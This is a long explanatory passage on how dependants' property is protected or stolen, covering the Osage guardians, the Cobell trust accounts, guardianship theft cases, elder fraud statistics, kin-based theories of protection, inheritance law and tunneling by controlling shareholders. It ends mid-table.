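Some of the gains would also be easy to reverse. Dompeling (2026), Alaska's commissioner for family services, told the federal government that the state has saved all survivor benefits for the children since December 2025. But this is a departmental policy, and in May 2026 Alaska's legislators left out of a bill a proposed ban on the state taking the money. Federal officials have also changed their position on this practice, defending it in 2003 and condemning it in 2025, and *Keffeler*, which allows it, is still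 the law.

Arizona has gone further by requiring the state to report to a judge. Its 2023 law already barred the child safety department from using a child's benefits to pay for her care, and required it to give the child and her attorney a yearly account. Under SB 1496, enacted on 19 June 2026, the department applies to be payee at first but can stay payee only if no other appropriate person is available. It must file evidence that it has searched for such a person within 30 days of being approved as payee, and again at each later review or planning hearing. The judge therefore sees who controls the money even if the child never complains. It is too early to know how closely judges will read these filings.

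### The Osage guardians

In the 1920s the Osage of Oklahoma were among the richest people in the world. The tribe had earlier lost its land in Kansas, but it owned the oil under its Oklahoma reservation in common. Under an act of 1906, the income was divided into 2,229 equal shares, called headrights. In 1923 the oil brought in about $30 million, or roughly $13,000 a headright.

Many Osage could not spend this money freely. In 1912 Congress had given Oklahoma's county courts authority over the property of Osage orphans and of adults whom a court ruled incompetent. In practice, these rulings depended heavily on ancestry, and Osage with little or no white ancestry were the most likely to get a guardian. The judge usually chose a local white businessman or lawyer as guardian and later approved his accounts. A 1921 law capped payments at $1,000 a quarter for most adults without a certificate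 of competency.

Guardians sold their wards goods at inflated prices, took kickbacks from shopkeepers and stole outright. David Grann's *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017) cites a government study that estimated guardians had taken at least $8 million directly from their wards' restricted accounts before 1925.

Many people noticed the guardians' abuses. The Osage complained, and the 1912 act required anyone filing papers in these cases to send copies to the federal superintendent, who could appear in court for the owner. The weakness was in how cases were decided, because elected county judges were ruling on guardians they had appointed themselves, who were often prominent among their voters. Enforcement was also weak. In 1924 the Interior Department charged about two dozen guardians with corruption, and all of them settled out of court.

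Some people killed Osage to inherit their headrights. At least two dozen Osage were killed or died in suspicious circumstances in these years, several of them in a plot by the rancher William Hale to collect a family's headrights. In 1923 the tribal council asked for federal investigators, who eventually secured Hale's conviction. In 1925, thirteen years after handing the estates to the county courts, Congress barred people without Indian ancestry from inheriting headrights from Osage of half or more Indian ancestry. The law removed one motive for murder but did not return what the guardians had stolen.

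### The accounts nobody could reconstruct

The federal government managed money for many other Native Americans itself. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, it divided reservations into individual plots, which it held in trust and leased for grazing, timber and oil. It was supposed to pay the income into Individual Indian Money accounts. By the 1990s there were about 300,000 accounts, and the government could not say how much should be in them. Leases and payment records had gone missing over a century, and plots had passed to so many heirs that some owners held tiny fractions of a plot.

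Elouise Cobell, a banker and former treasurer of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, had been asking officials about the accounts for years. In 1994 Congress required the Interior Department by law to account for the money. Cobell sued in 1996 because the department still had not done so. Judge Royce Lamberth ruled in 1999 that the government had breached its duties as trustee, and an appeals court largely agreed in 2001. Lamberth also held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to produce documents. During the case the Treasury destroyed 162 boxes of potentially relevant records and did not tell the court for months.

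The owners had noticed, complained and won, but could not make the government comply. In 2006 the appeals court took the case away from Lamberth because it thought his criticism of the Interior Department had gone too far. His successor, James Robertson, concluded in 2008 that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress was willing to provide. The plaintiffs asked for about $47 billion, and he awarded $455.6 million. In 2009 the appeals court threw out that award and told the government to produce the best accounting it could with the funds available.

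By then the plaintiffs faced years more litigation with no certain payment, and the Obama administration wanted to end a dispute that had cost a great deal and embarrassed several administrations. In December 2009, after months of negotiation, they agreed to settle for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion of the final package was for account holders, and $1.9 billion was for buying fractional interests in land from willing owners and transferring them to tribes. Most members of the class whose accounts the government had failed to explain would get $1,000 each, and those with claims for mismanagement would get more under a formula based on past account activity.

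Nobody could reconstruct the accounts, so these sums were a compromise rather than a measure of what each owner had lost. The deal also needed an act of Congress, which took another year, and court challenges to it lasted until late 2012. Cobell died in 2011. The first payments went out in December 2012, more than sixteen years after she sued and 125 years after the allotment act.

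## Older people, guardians and financial exploitation

The retired widow can vote and move her savings, but she may lose both powers if she develops dementia, because a court can then put someone else in charge of her affairs.

### How a court takes over an adult's affairs

The details vary between American states, but the process starts with a petition. Suppose the widow has stopped paying her bills and her son asks the local court to appoint a guardian. The judge hears evidence, usually including a doctor's, on whether she can still manage. Some courts also send their own investigator. In Alaska, a "court visitor" looks into her situation and recommends what the judge should do.

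If the judge finds the widow incapacitated, the court appoints a guardian, who may be her son, a professional, a charity or a public agency. A guardian of the estate, whom many states call a conservator, controls her money. A guardian of the person makes her other decisions, such as which medical care she receives. One guardian can do both jobs. The widow typically loses the right to sign contracts, sell her house, marry and vote, according to *Guardianships* (2010), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress.

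The guardian then lists everything she owns in an inventory, so that the court knows what should be there. Some states also require a bond, which works like insurance for her. If a guardian with a $200,000 bond steals $50,000, the bonding company pays her estate $50,000 and tries to recover it from him. Most states require the guardian to file accounts, usually once a year, showing what came in and what he spent.

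Guardianship, unlike a private trust, gives a court the job of noticing losses. This only helps if guardians file accounts and somebody at the court reads them. In Alabama in 2009, a guardian had to report only when the court ordered it at an interested person's request.

### Powers of attorney

The widow could avoid all this by signing a power of attorney while she is well. The document authorises her son to act as her agent, and a durable one stays valid after she loses capacity. It is cheap and private, and she chooses the agent herself. He owes her fiduciary duties, but he usually does not give a court an inventory, a bond or yearly accounts. She can cancel the power while she is competent, but after that he may be the only person who sees her bank statements.

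*Scan of the Legal, Policy, and Practice Context and Considerations* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) cites a six-state study of adult protective services, the agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults. The study found that financial exploitation was more likely through misuse of a power of attorney than through a guardian. This is weak evidence that court supervision of guardians prevents exploitation, since powers of attorney are presumably far more common than guardianships.

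One of GAO's cases shows how much a person can sign away without a hearing. A Missouri taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery used to drive a retired antiques dealer to restaurants and the bank. After the dealer had a fall and brain surgery, the driver told the nursing home he was the dealer's caretaker. Lawyers helped him become the dealer's legal representative, conservator and co-trustee through signed documents. No probate court held a hearing, because the dealer, who had Alzheimer's disease, appeared to consent. The federal prosecutor suspected that many of the signatures were not the dealer's.

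The driver embezzled more than $640,000 and spent some of it on a Hummer. Police acting on a tip found the dealer confined to a basement and severely dehydrated. He died 12 days later, aged 87.

### Twenty cases of theft by guardians

GAO tried to find out whether abuse by guardians was widespread. It found hundreds of allegations made between 1990 and 2010 in 45 states and the District of Columbia, but no organisation that counted them. It therefore examined 20 closed cases in which a court or regulator had found the guardian guilty or liable within the previous 15 years. It favoured cases with professional guardians, many victims or large losses, and also considered geography and whether federal money was involved.

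In these cases guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. The average was about $34,000 each, but the losses were very uneven. A Colorado accountant took $2 million from a 101-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease.

In six of the 20 cases, the court failed to screen the guardian properly. An Iowa court gave an accountant control of an estate worth hundreds of thousands of dollars five years after the federal government filed a tax lien of $25,783 against him. A New York lawyer had declared bankruptcy three years before her appointment.

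Courts failed to supervise the guardian in 12 cases. One Colorado conservator filed no interim financial reports for three years. When the family asked, the court's examiners said they lacked the time and knowledge to deal with it. In California, two employees of a public guardian's office stole $97,000 from 20 people. A court official there said there were not enough staff even to track all the cases.

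In 11 cases, courts and federal agencies did not share what they knew. The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped paying a veteran's benefits to a North Carolina guardian who had failed to file two years of accounts, then resumed when he sent them in. The department never told the local court. The guardian misappropriated $332,730 over 14 years.

GAO also tested the certification that some states offer or require for professional guardians. Its investigators invented two applicants, one with $30,000 of debt and a repossessed car, the other with a dead person's Social Security number. Both obtained certification or met the requirements in Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina. Exam supervisors accepted fake driving licences, and New York's seven-hour course had no test at the end. GAO had picked states that did not check fingerprints, so stricter states might have caught the applicants.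 Relatives are usually exempt from certification.

Getting the money back was harder than winning a judgment. Courts ordered repayment in seven of the ten cases GAO describes in most detail.

| Guardian | Ordered to repay | Repaid by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado accountant | Over $2,500,000 | $4,366 |
| Missouri taxi driver | $640,820 | Nothing |
| Kansas social worker and his wife | $534,806 | About $170,000 |
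| New York lawyer | $403,149 | Nothing |
| Connecticut lawyer | Over $120,000 | About $71,000 |
| Two California public employees | About $103,000 | About $72,000 |
| District of Columbia lawyer | $97,000 | $70,000, from bonding companies |

Together they had repaid about 9% of what they owed. The taxi driver went to prison for eight years and the Colorado accountant for twelve, which may deter others but did little for their victims. In the District of Columbia case, the lawyer's secretary had stolen nearly $50,000 and vanished, but the victims still recovered most of the money owed from the lawyer's insurers.

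### A guardianship company in Alaska

In 1992 a navy veteran with schizophrenia inherited $90,000, and an Alaskan court appointed a private company as his conservator. By 1995 the money was gone. In February 1996 the court nevertheless made the company his guardian as well.

That December it told a court visitor to examine the spending. She found that the company had bought mental health support for him at a rate 1,500% higher than necessary, charged for improper travel and billed for several staff providing the same service. The court moved him to a second company, which former employees of the first had set up. When concerns arose about that one too, it moved him to a state agency, which sued both companies in 1999.

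The first company went on managing other people's money. Between about 1998 and 2002, its officers stole or mismanaged an estimated $454,416 belonging to its wards. The executive director used company cheques for his mortgage, credit cards and children's church camp. GAO counts at least 78 victims, so the average loss was probably under $6,000, hardly enough to justify a lawsuit. But because the wards shared a guardian, a court might well have stopped the losses by checking all the company's accounts after the visitor's findings.

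The company filed for bankruptcy in 2002. The veteran settled for $42,500, less than half of his inheritance, and other wards recovered part of their losses. A suspicious fire had destroyed important records, so nobody may ever know the full amount lost. Prosecutors filed no charges.

### How common theft by guardians is

GAO chose its cases for proven wrongdoing, so they cannot be used to estimate how often guardians steal. Its later report, *Elder Abuse* (2016), concluded that the national extent of such theft was still unknown. Court officials in six states could not give GAO reliable figures.

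In 2023, Teaster and colleagues still found no reliable data on how many adult guardianships involve abuse. Even the states with the best records and the most active monitoring could not say how much abuse they had confirmed. Teaster and colleagues put the best estimate of open adult guardianships at 1.3 million, based on inconsistent reports from selected states.

Part of the explanation is that court software tracks a lawsuit until the judge decides it, and then the clerk closes the file. A guardianship needs the court's attention for years after the decision, yet some states mark the case "closed" when the judge appoints the guardian.

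### Fraud by strangers

Older people who still control their own money can lose it to strangers who persuade them to send it. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, up 59% in a year, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints rose by 37%, to about 201,000, and the average loss was $38,500. Investment scams accounted for $3.5 billion, nearly double the 2024 figure, and fake technical support for $1 billion.

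Older people are not necessarily easier to fool than younger adults. They reported losing money to fraud less often, according to *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), an annual report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. About 74% of their fraud reports in 2024 mentioned no loss. They may be better at spotting scams, or just more willing to report them. But those who did lose money typically lost more than younger adults. In the FTC's 2025 data, losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older people's loss reports and 70% of the money lost, according to Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (2026).

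In one common scheme, a caller claims to be from a bank or a government agency and warns a widow that her savings are at risk unless she moves them at once. Some callers pretend to be from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). FTC staff now phone people who seem to be in the middle of such a scam, but can find it hard to convince them that the call is genuine.

Scammers also try to keep other people from noticing. Novak describes a Michigan woman in her seventies who lost $175,000 to scammers posing as the actor Johnny Depp. They told her to hide the payments from her family. For victims aged 80 and over, someone else filed about 16% of the reports the FTC received directly in 2024. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the whole age group. This may be because relatives notice mainly the large losses, or because the people who lose most are the least able to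 report the loss themselves.

### Why reported and estimated losses differ

Older people reported about $3 billion in fraud losses to the FTC for 2025. The agency estimates that the true total was between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). For 2024, the reported total was $2.4 billion and the estimated range was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion.

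First, the FTC adds some complaints made to the FBI and allocates losses from people who did not give their age. This raises older people's reported losses to about $5.3 billion. The FTC then has to guess how many victims report.

The best evidence on how often victims report fraud comes from a study that compared customer records from nine FTC cases with complaints in the agency's database. In cases with average losses under $1,000, 2% of victims had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases with higher average losses. At a reporting rate of 6.7%, each reported dollar represents about $15 lost. For its low estimate, the FTC instead assumes that everyone who loses $10,000 or more reports it.

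The table applies these rates to older people's losses in 2024, in billions of dollars. Because the figures are rounded, the high total is slightly lower than the FTC's.

| Size of individual loss | Reported | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| $10,000 or more | 5.1 | 5.1 | 76 |
| Total | 5.3 | 10.1 | 81 |

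The whole gap between the low and high estimates comes from the third row. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the 6.7% is an extrapolation for the losses that matter most. But some victims of large frauds almost certainly don't report them, so $10 billion is probably too low. If one in four victims reported, the total would be about $25 billion.

The FBI separately counted $7.7 billion in losses from reported internet crime. Its data overlaps with the FTC's, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

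### The part played by AI

The FBI's 2025 figures are the first to list older people's losses to scams involving AI separately. Older people reported losing $352 million to these scams in 3,143 complaints, or 4.5% of their total reported losses. The average loss per complaint was about $112,000, nearly three times the average for all complaints from older people.

Scammers use AI to write thousands of conversations, each adapted to its target, and to fake videos of celebrities recommending an investment. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses that people of all ages reported. Victims reported losing only about $5 million to distress scams, the much-publicised calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble.

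The 4.5% depends on victims knowing that AI was involved, and many cannot tell. The FBI makes this point about investment scams, where losses from all complaints exceeded $8 billion. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud against all ages at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. Its estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the reported total. Scaling up reported losses this way may correct for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without realising that AI was involved.

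AI probably also makes people with modest savings worth targeting. A romance scam used to take weeks of somebody's time, so the scammer needed a fairly rich target. If software handles the conversation, the scam takes much less of that time.

### Audits, bonds, bank holds and lighter arrangements

Victims of fraud by strangers rarely get much back. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the FTC for 2025, according to *New FBI Report* from AARP, the lobby group for older Americans. The FTC returned $311 million to consumers of all ages in fiscal 2025, about 2% of that amount. It has asked Congress to restore its power to win refunds in federal court, but stopping payments before they leave would be better.

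Some states let banks hold a transfer that they suspect is part of a scam. A hold gives the bank time to call the customer or a relative, and it stops the transfer until it expires, even if the customer believes the scammer. But banks sometimes block a payment that the customer has a right to make. The American Bankers Association has surveyed its members on whether they use these laws, but how much money the holds save remains unclear. Banks could also act sooner if phone companies shared data on scam texts. In an FTC working group, the two industries could not agree on what to share.

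The obvious remedy for exploitation in guardianships is to check the accounts. Minnesota has had a central team of auditors since 2012. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment* describes how conservators file their accounts electronically and the auditors review them and report to the judge and the parties. Other states have sought to adapt the model. It addresses the most frequent failure in GAO's cases, and the District of Columbia court thought that reading the bank statements would probably have exposed the secretary's thefts. These cases give good reason to expect audits to work, but they don't measure how much theft audits prevent. An auditor who sees only the guardian's own summary could still miss a forged cheque.

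A bond can repay stolen money even when nobody catches the thief in time. Bonds may also keep out some bad guardians, because many bonding companies check an applicant's credit, which none of the certifying bodies in GAO's test did. But courts do not always confirm that a guardian has a bond, and a bond covers losses only up to its limit, so an estate that grows after the appointment needs a larger one.

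The least restrictive approach is to avoid full guardianship where possible. Colorado law requires judges, whenever feasible, to give a guardian only the powers that the person's limitations make necessary. A judge might let the widow keep her current account and her vote while a conservator manages her investments. If she only needs help with her Social Security, a representative payee may be enough. These arrangements preserve more of her freedom, but state records are too poor to show whether they lead to more theft or less.

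A power of attorney preserves still more of the widow's freedom, but without the court's supervision. She could replace some of that supervision by, for example, having the document require her son to send her daughter a yearly account and copies of the bank statements.

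## Protection by family compared with protection by rules

A widow who uses a legal document to make her son send yearly accounts to her daughter is also relying on her family. The document protects the widow only if her daughter cares enough to read the accounts and, if necessary, confront her brother. Biologists and economists have several theories about why the daughter might care.

### Hamilton's rule

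In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton argued that natural selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c,

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is 1/2 between parent and child or full siblings, 1/4 between uncle and niece, and 1/8 between first cousins. Hamilton measured costs and benefits in offspring, but money will do as a rough substitute.

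Suppose defending a nine-year-old girl's house would cost a relative 100 in time and legal fees. By Hamilton's rule, her mother would defend it if the girl gained more than 200, her uncle if more than 400, and her cousin if more than 800, while an unrelated neighbour would never defend it.

The same arithmetic also predicts theft by relatives. An uncle who takes 100 from the girl gains 100 and counts her loss at a quarter of its size, so he gains overall unless the loss harms her by more than 400. Relatives should be most reliable when the dependant needs the money far more than they do, which is more likely with a hungry infant than with a girl who has a large investment account. An elderly widow is even less protected, because she will have no more children.

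Hamilton's rule describes what evolution favours, and people may follow it only loosely. Francesconi, Pollak and Tabasso (2023), in *Unequal bequests*, describe a Swedish study in which adopted children inherited less than half as much as their parents' biological children. The gap seems to have come from adopted stepchildren, since children with two adoptive parents received no less than biological children. In American data, Francesconi and colleagues found that stepparents were less likely to plan unequal bequests the longer they had lived with their stepchildren. Living together apparently creates much of the attachment that the theory attributes to shared genes.

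### The rotten kid theorem

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1974 that even a selfish child may protect the family's wealth. Bergstrom (2005) explains Becker's reasoning in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*. If a caring head of the household gives money to everyone, each child's final share depends on the family's total income, so each child does best by making that total as large as possible.

Suppose a mother has 100,000, her son and daughter have 25,000 each, and she gives them enough to leave all three with 50,000. The son finds a way to gain 10,000 that would cost his mother 16,000. If he took it, the family's total would fall to 144,000, and she would adjust her gifts so that each of them had 48,000. He is therefore 2,000 better off leaving her money alone, even if he cares nothing for her.

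But if he takes 60,000 from her account, he has 85,000, and she and her daughter are left to share 65,000. She cannot make up the loss by cutting her gifts to him, because they cannot go below zero. The theorem requires the head of the household to move last and to be rich enough to keep giving to every child whatever the children do. It therefore does not cover a mother with dementia, who no longer moves last, or a nine-year-old heir, who was never the head.

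The theorem also fails in more ordinary families. A child who values leisure may work too little in order to attract a larger gift, and one who can choose when to spend may run through his savings and come back for more. In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), Bergstrom identified the condition that the theorem needs. Each child's utility must take the form

A(a)x + B(a),

where x is the child's spending and a stands for everything the family members do. B can differ between children, but A must be the same for all of them. Otherwise a child can profit by reducing the family's income in a way that makes it cheaper for the parent to please him than to please his sister.

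### Inheritance as a way to secure attention

Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985), in *The Strategic Bequest Motive*, proposed that parents use an inheritance to influence their children. A widow with 200,000 and two children might tell them that a child who stops visiting will get nothing. If each child would give up 60,000 to avoid ten years of visits, both will keep coming, because a child who stopped would lose a share of 100,000.

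A parent's threat to disinherit children who neglect her has to be credible. She needs at least two possible heirs, since nobody believes a parent who threatens to disinherit everyone, and she must commit to leaving an estate of a certain size. In American survey data, Bernheim and colleagues found that children visited and phoned more when their parents had more wealth to leave.

Later results are mixed. Perozek (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Strategic Bequest Motive*, showed that the children's own characteristics strongly affect how much attention they give, so an analysis has to allow for them. Angelini (2007), in *The strategic bequest motive*, did so with data on 14,690 adult children in ten European countries. Children contacted their parents more often if the parents had more property, mainly housing, while financial wealth made no clear difference. Angelini suggests that a house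 is a more believable promise of inheritance because a parent can't easily sell it in secret. Attentive children might also cause parents to keep more wealth, so to rule this out she predicted wealth from the parent's education and the number of rooms in the house. This only partly solves the problem, because a roomy house may itself attract visits.

The strongest evidence against the theory comes from twins. Behrman and Rosenzweig (2002), in *Parental Allocations to Children*, surveyed twins born in Minnesota between 1936 and 1955. Twins with a living parent did not visit that parent equally, yet 92% of those whose parents had both died said that their twin had inherited the same amount. In 265 pairs, each twin reported both inheritances, so the survey could separate real differences from faulty memory. Real differences between twins accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in inheritances.

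Behrman and Rosenzweig concluded that threats of disinheritance are not credible. A defender of the theory could reply that parents never have to carry out a threat that works, and that they may expect fewer visits from a child who lives far away. The inheritances were also small, averaging about $17,000 in 1993 dollars, and a third of the twins received nothing.

Unequal wills are more common than the twins suggest. According to Francesconi and colleagues, more than a third of American parents with wills plan to divide their estates unequally, but these are mostly parents with stepchildren or with children they never see. Some children probably give their parents more attention in the hope of an inheritance, but equal division still seems too common for this to be the main reason children visit.

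Expecting to inherit also gives relatives a selfish reason to watch each other. If a son steals 100,000 of his mother's 200,000, a daughter who expected half the estate loses 50,000. But she loses the same amount if her mother spends 100,000 on a good nursing home, so she can have the same selfish reason to oppose that spending.

### How often the thief is a relative

All three theories leave room for relatives who steal, and many do. How many depends on what the researchers count.

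*Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*, a population survey by Peterson and colleagues, found that relatives were responsible in 57.9% of cases, friends and neighbours in 16.9%, and paid home aides in 14.9%, as Medical Xpress (2014) reported. Together these groups account for about 90% of cases, so strangers were evidently responsible for few of them. Bolkan, Stum and Teaster (2019), in *Elder Financial Abuse in Families*, also give a figure of 90%, but for relatives and "trusted others" combined.

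By contrast, about 80% of the bank reports of elder exploitation analysed by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, involved scams by strangers or impostors, and about 20% involved theft by someone the victim trusted. FinCEN found that adult children were responsible for nearly 40% of the thefts, or roughly 8% of all the reports. In an earlier FinCEN analysis, the average theft was more than twice as large as the average scam, so relatives' share of the money was probably higher than their share of the cases. Banks may also miss many family thefts, because they can't easily tell whether a son withdrawing cash with his mother's card is stealing from her or doing her shopping.

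A programme that helps exploited older people in Detroit falls in between. *Trust and Betrayal Trauma in Older Adult Financial Exploitation* (Hall, Lichtenberg and Gomez, 2023) reports that 32 of the programme's 95 clients had been exploited by someone they trusted.

These figures don't show that a relative is more likely to steal than an outsider in the same position. Relatives do most of the shopping and banking for older people who need help, so they have far more opportunities to steal. In Peterson's survey, relatives were responsible for 3.9 times as many cases as paid aides. If more than about four times as many older people rely on relatives as on aides, each relative is less likely to steal than each aide. That seems quite possible, but confirming it would require counting the helpers who don't steal.

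The same caution applies to guardians. Gurnon reports in *If Your Parent Has a Guardian, Be On Guard* that experts think most guardians are relatives. Many guardians who steal will therefore be relatives too. One such guardian, a Virginia woman, took $11,645 from her 83-year-old aunt to buy a friend a pickup truck.

### Widows and orphans where courts are weak

Research on widows in sub-Saharan Africa suggests that affection alone is not enough to protect dependants where courts hardly function. In many communities there, custom gives a dead man's land to his own relatives, who may evict his widow and take the furniture and livestock.

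*Widows' Land Security in the Era of HIV/AIDS* (Chapoto, Jayne and Mason, 2011) used a survey that visited more than 5,000 rural Zambian households in 2001 and again in 2004. Within one to three years of a husband's death, households headed by his widow controlled on average 35% less land than before. Some widows may have given up fields they no longer had the labour to farm, but widows related to the local headman kept more of their land, which suggests that power mattered too. *Widowhood and Asset Inheritance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Peterman, 2012) found that fewer than half of widows across 15 countries reported inheriting any of their husband's assets.

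Zambia passed a law in 1989 giving widows and children most of the estate of a man who dies without a will, but it excludes land held under customary tenure, which covers most of the countryside. Zimbabwe's law is more generous, but a widow there can still fail to benefit from it. For *You Will Get Nothing* (2017), Human Rights Watch interviewed 59 Zimbabwean widows, many of whom had married under custom and had no marriage certificate. To inherit, such a widow has to prove the marriage, and the court may ask her husband's relatives to confirm it, even though they get the property if they deny the marriage.

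There is less evidence about property taken from orphans, partly because children usually lose it along with their mother. But *Orphans in Africa* (Case, Paxson and Ableidinger, 2004) examined how households treat the orphans they take in, comparing school enrolment in ten countries. Orphans were less likely to be in school than other children in the same household, so poverty could not fully explain the gap. The main reason was that orphans more often lived with distant relatives or unrelated adults. This fits Hamilton's rule well, though close relatives are also likely to have known the child longer.

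### What affection and rules each miss

A daughter who visits every week may notice an unpaid bill months before a court receives the yearly accounts, and she can telephone her brother that evening. Family oversight like this costs almost nothing and works even where there is no court. But a person without a caring relative cannot demand one, and affection may not protect the owner when the thief is also someone the family loves.

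Chan and Stum (2020), in *Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, mapped 23 families in which a relative had exploited an older person. Most cases had never reached the authorities. Fifteen of the families had more than one perpetrator, so having several relatives does not necessarily give an owner several independent protectors. One care worker quoted in *Responding to Older Adult Maltreatment* thought that older people are often reluctant to complain because the culprits are usually their children and grandchildren.

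Relatives who do step in can suffer serious hardship. Kilaberia and Stum (2020) studied 28 such relatives, mostly the victims' adult children, in *Concerned Family Members' Help-Seeking in Elder Family Financial Exploitation*. These relatives gathered evidence, learned how unfamiliar agencies worked and took over the victim's finances. Some lost sleep, paid lawyers and took time off work, and some faced threats or violence. By Hamilton's rule, the benefit to the victim would have to be larger for a cousin to do the same, because a cousin is less closely related than a child.

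Rules protect people even if nobody loves them. When an American parent dies without a will, state law divides whatever does not go to the surviving spouse equally among the children. A son who has not called for twenty years gets as much as the daughter who nursed her mother. A stepchild gets nothing, however close they were. These rules matter a good deal because 38% of the deceased in Francesconi and colleagues' sample had left no will.

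But somebody has to invoke a rule, and that person is often a relative, who may do so for bad reasons. Gurnon describes a woman in her eighties who visited her daughter in Maine. The daughter kept her there against her will and pressed her to sign a power of attorney. The mother refused, escaped and ended up in hospital. The daughter then applied for guardianship and put her in a nursing home. After the court granted the guardianship, nobody filed any documents with it.

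An official who routinely checks accounts can notice a theft without a relative's help. Minnesota's auditors found that money belonging to a man with a brain injury who lived in a nursing home had apparently been spent on nail salons and women's clothes.

### Laws that combine family and rules

In most of continental Europe, parents cannot completely disinherit their children. French law reserves half the estate for an only child, two-thirds for two children and three-quarters for three or more. A French widow with €200,000 and two children must leave each of them at least €66,667, and can leave the remaining third to anyone.

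This protects an unloved child, but it gives the widow less influence over her children. In the earlier example, a child who stopped visiting risked 100,000. In France the child risks only 33,333, which is less than the 60,000 the visits cost. Angelini found that children were in touch more often where the law let parents give away more of their estates. But the countries differ in many other ways, and she could adjust only for broad regions.

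Louisiana limits the trade-off by reserving a share of the estate only for children who are 23 or younger or permanently unable to look after themselves. These heirs are the least able to earn a living, and are often too young or too ill to give their parents much attention in return.

Someone still has to claim a reserved share. In Germany, the share is a claim for money against whoever inherits. If a girl's father leaves everything to her mother, the girl has a claim against the parent who would normally act for her. German law therefore suspends the time limit on claims between parents and children until the child turns 21. In the United States, by contrast, a beneficiary can lose her claim within a year of a report being sent to her father.

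German law also has a court supervise how parents manage a child's property. Parents need the family court's approval to sell a child's house, and they must normally give the court an inventory if the child inherits more than €15,000. The court has no reliable way to tell in advance which parents would cheat their child, so most of the parents who do this paperwork are ones for whom it is unnecessary.

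Jackie Coogan, a child film star of the 1920s, earned an estimated $3 million to $4 million. His mother and stepfather spent most of it, and under the law of the time a child's earnings belonged to the parents. He sued in 1938 and recovered about $126,000. In response, California passed a law the next year to protect child performers, and strengthened it in 2000. Child performers now own their earnings. Employers must generally pay 15% of a child's gross pay into a trust account that nobody can draw on until the child turns 18, while the parents still manage the other 85%.

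## Minority shareholders and the controlling owner

A family that holds most of a company's votes chooses the directors, and the directors decide which suppliers the company uses, what it pays its executives and whether shareholders get a dividend. Any of these decisions can move money to the family from a shareholder who owns 0.01% of the company.

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, traced the ultimate owners of large companies in 27 wealthy economies. Most of these companies had a controlling owner, typically a family or the state, except where the law protected shareholders very well. In the United States, a minority of large listed firms have a controlling owner, but Bebchuk and Hamdani, in *Agency Costs of Controlling Shareholders*, count Berkshire Hathaway, Facebook and Google among them.

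### How a family controls more than it owns

Suppose the family owns 51% of a holding company, whose only asset is 51% of the operating company in which the man has his shares. The family picks the holding company's board, which uses the holding company's votes to pick the operating company's board. But the family is entitled to only 51% of 51% of the operating company's profits, or 26%. If the operating company is worth 1 billion, the family controls it with a stake worth 260 million. This arrangement is called a pyramid. A third layer would cut the family's share of the profits to 13% but leave it in control.

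Now suppose the operating company pays 10 million too much to a supplier that the family owns outright. The family gains 10 million through the supplier and loses 2.6 million through the pyramid, so it is 7.4 million better off. The holding company's other shareholders lose 2.5 million, and the operating company's minority shareholders lose 4.9 million. The man's share of these losses is 1,000.

Shares with extra votes have a similar effect. If the family's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the family can have nearly 53% of the votes with only 10% of the shares.

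### How the money leaves

Economists call the overpriced supply contract tunneling, which means moving assets or profits out of a company to benefit its controlling shareholder. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) traces the word to the Czech Republic, where controlling shareholders stripped companies as if through an underground tunnel.

The company can also sell its products to the family too cheaply, lend to the family's other businesses and never press for repayment, or guarantee their debts. It can overpay relatives who work there. The family can take for itself a business opportunity that the company would have pursued. In a forced buyout, or freeze-out, the controller makes the remaining shareholders sell to it, often at a price it has influenced. The controller can also have the company issue it new shares at a low price.

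A controlling family can divert value from a company without any deal between the two. Bebchuk and Hamdani give the example of a company acquiring a media outlet. Suppose it overpays for a newspaper whose friendly coverage helps the family's other businesses. The small shareholders have helped pay for the family's publicity, but a rule against self-dealing doesn't apply because the seller is a stranger. Bebchuk and Hamdani conclude that even strict self-dealing rules cannot stop a controller with several businesses from diverting value. They would make controllers disclose their other significant businesses, or limit the size of business groups.

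### When diversion pays

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, model the controller's choice. Let a be the controller's share of profits and s the fraction of profits it diverts. Diversion has costs, such as setting up intermediary companies and running legal risks, and these costs rise with k, the strength of shareholder protection. In the simplest version, the cost is ½ks², so for each unit of profit the controller ends up with

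a(1 − s) + s − ½ks².

Diverting one more unit brings in 1, but the controller loses a in dividends and ks in extra costs. It therefore stops when ks = 1 − a, or

s = (1 − a)/k,

unless k is so low that it takes everything. The table applies this to a company with profits of 100.

| Controller's share | k | Diverted | Controller ends up with | Other shareholders get | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
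| 30% | 7 | 10 | 33.5 | 63 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 50 | 47.5 | 35 | 17.5 |
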